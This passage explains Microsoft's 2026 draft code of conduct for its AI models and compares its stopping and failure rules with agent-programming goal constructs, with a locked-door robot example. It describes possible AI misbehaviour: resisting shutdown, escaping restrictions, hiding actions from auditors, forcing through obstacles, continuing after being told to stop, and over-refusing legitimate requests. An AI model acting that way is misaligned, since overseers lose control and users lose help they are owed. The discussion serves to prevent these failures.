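Developers can also write rules about when a model should give up. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own MAI models. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) describes a chain of command in which the code comes first, then the policies of the organisation deploying the model, then the user's preferences. Models must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown. If succeeding at a task would "meaningfully violate" the code, the model must fail the task.

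Other clauses limit what a model may do in pursuit of a goal. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), models may not set their own goals, extend their access, get around restrictions in their environment or hide their actions from auditors. Kiến Thức's *Microsoft siết quy tắc để AI không thể tự vượt quyền* reports that when a situation is unclear, models must ask a person to confirm instead of widening the goal themselves.

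Several of these rules have counterparts in agent programming.

| Rule in Microsoft's draft | Closest counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Fail the task if success would violate the code | Failure condition | The rule concerns the means, while a failure condition usually describes the world |
| Stop at an agreed stopping condition | Relativised goal | The model must stop, whereas a relativised goal only permits it to |
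| Do not restart without new authorisation | The loop in Winikoff and colleagues' goal construct | The loop restarts by itself until the goal succeeds or fails |

Suppose room 12 is locked and the robot could force the door. If the goal fails only when builders have bricked up the room, it is still active, and nothing in the goal construct rules out force. Under a rule like Microsoft's, the robot must check each new plan and discard any that the rule forbids, including forcing the door. It can still look for a permitted plan, such as asking the manager for a key, and the goal ends in failure only if no permitted plan exists.

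Microsoft also plans to test how models stop. In one scenario, described in InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026), the model should halt a file transfer without reversing the completed steps on its own initiative. Harland and colleagues' assistant, by contrast, withdraws requests it has already made when it aborts a goal. This kind of cleanup is helpful if the designer has specified how to do it, but it could give a model that invents its own plans a reason to keep working after somebody has told it to stop.

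Microsoft drafted its AI code partly out of concern that AI may go to dangerous lengths to complete a task. In Business Standard's *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control*, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, calls the July incident involving Hugging Face "a warning shot".

Microsoft's draft code describes how models should behave and is not evidence that they do. Microsoft has not yet used it in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. To follow the rule on failing a task, a model must also recognise that its plan breaks the code and then act on this. The agents that identified an obstacle but did not stop properly show that recognition is not enough. Training that rewarded only stopping could make models useless, since a model that failed every task would never break the rule. So under the draft, models should also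 weigh the risk of harm against the downsides of refusing legitimate requests.

マイナビニュース's *「AIは人間ではなく道具」Microsoftが示したAI行動規範、Anthropicとの違いは* (2026) compares Microsoft's draft with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. In the constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude to accept human oversight and let people correct or block its actions. The companies disagree about whether a model might have moral status, but both want it to stop when authorized people tell it to.
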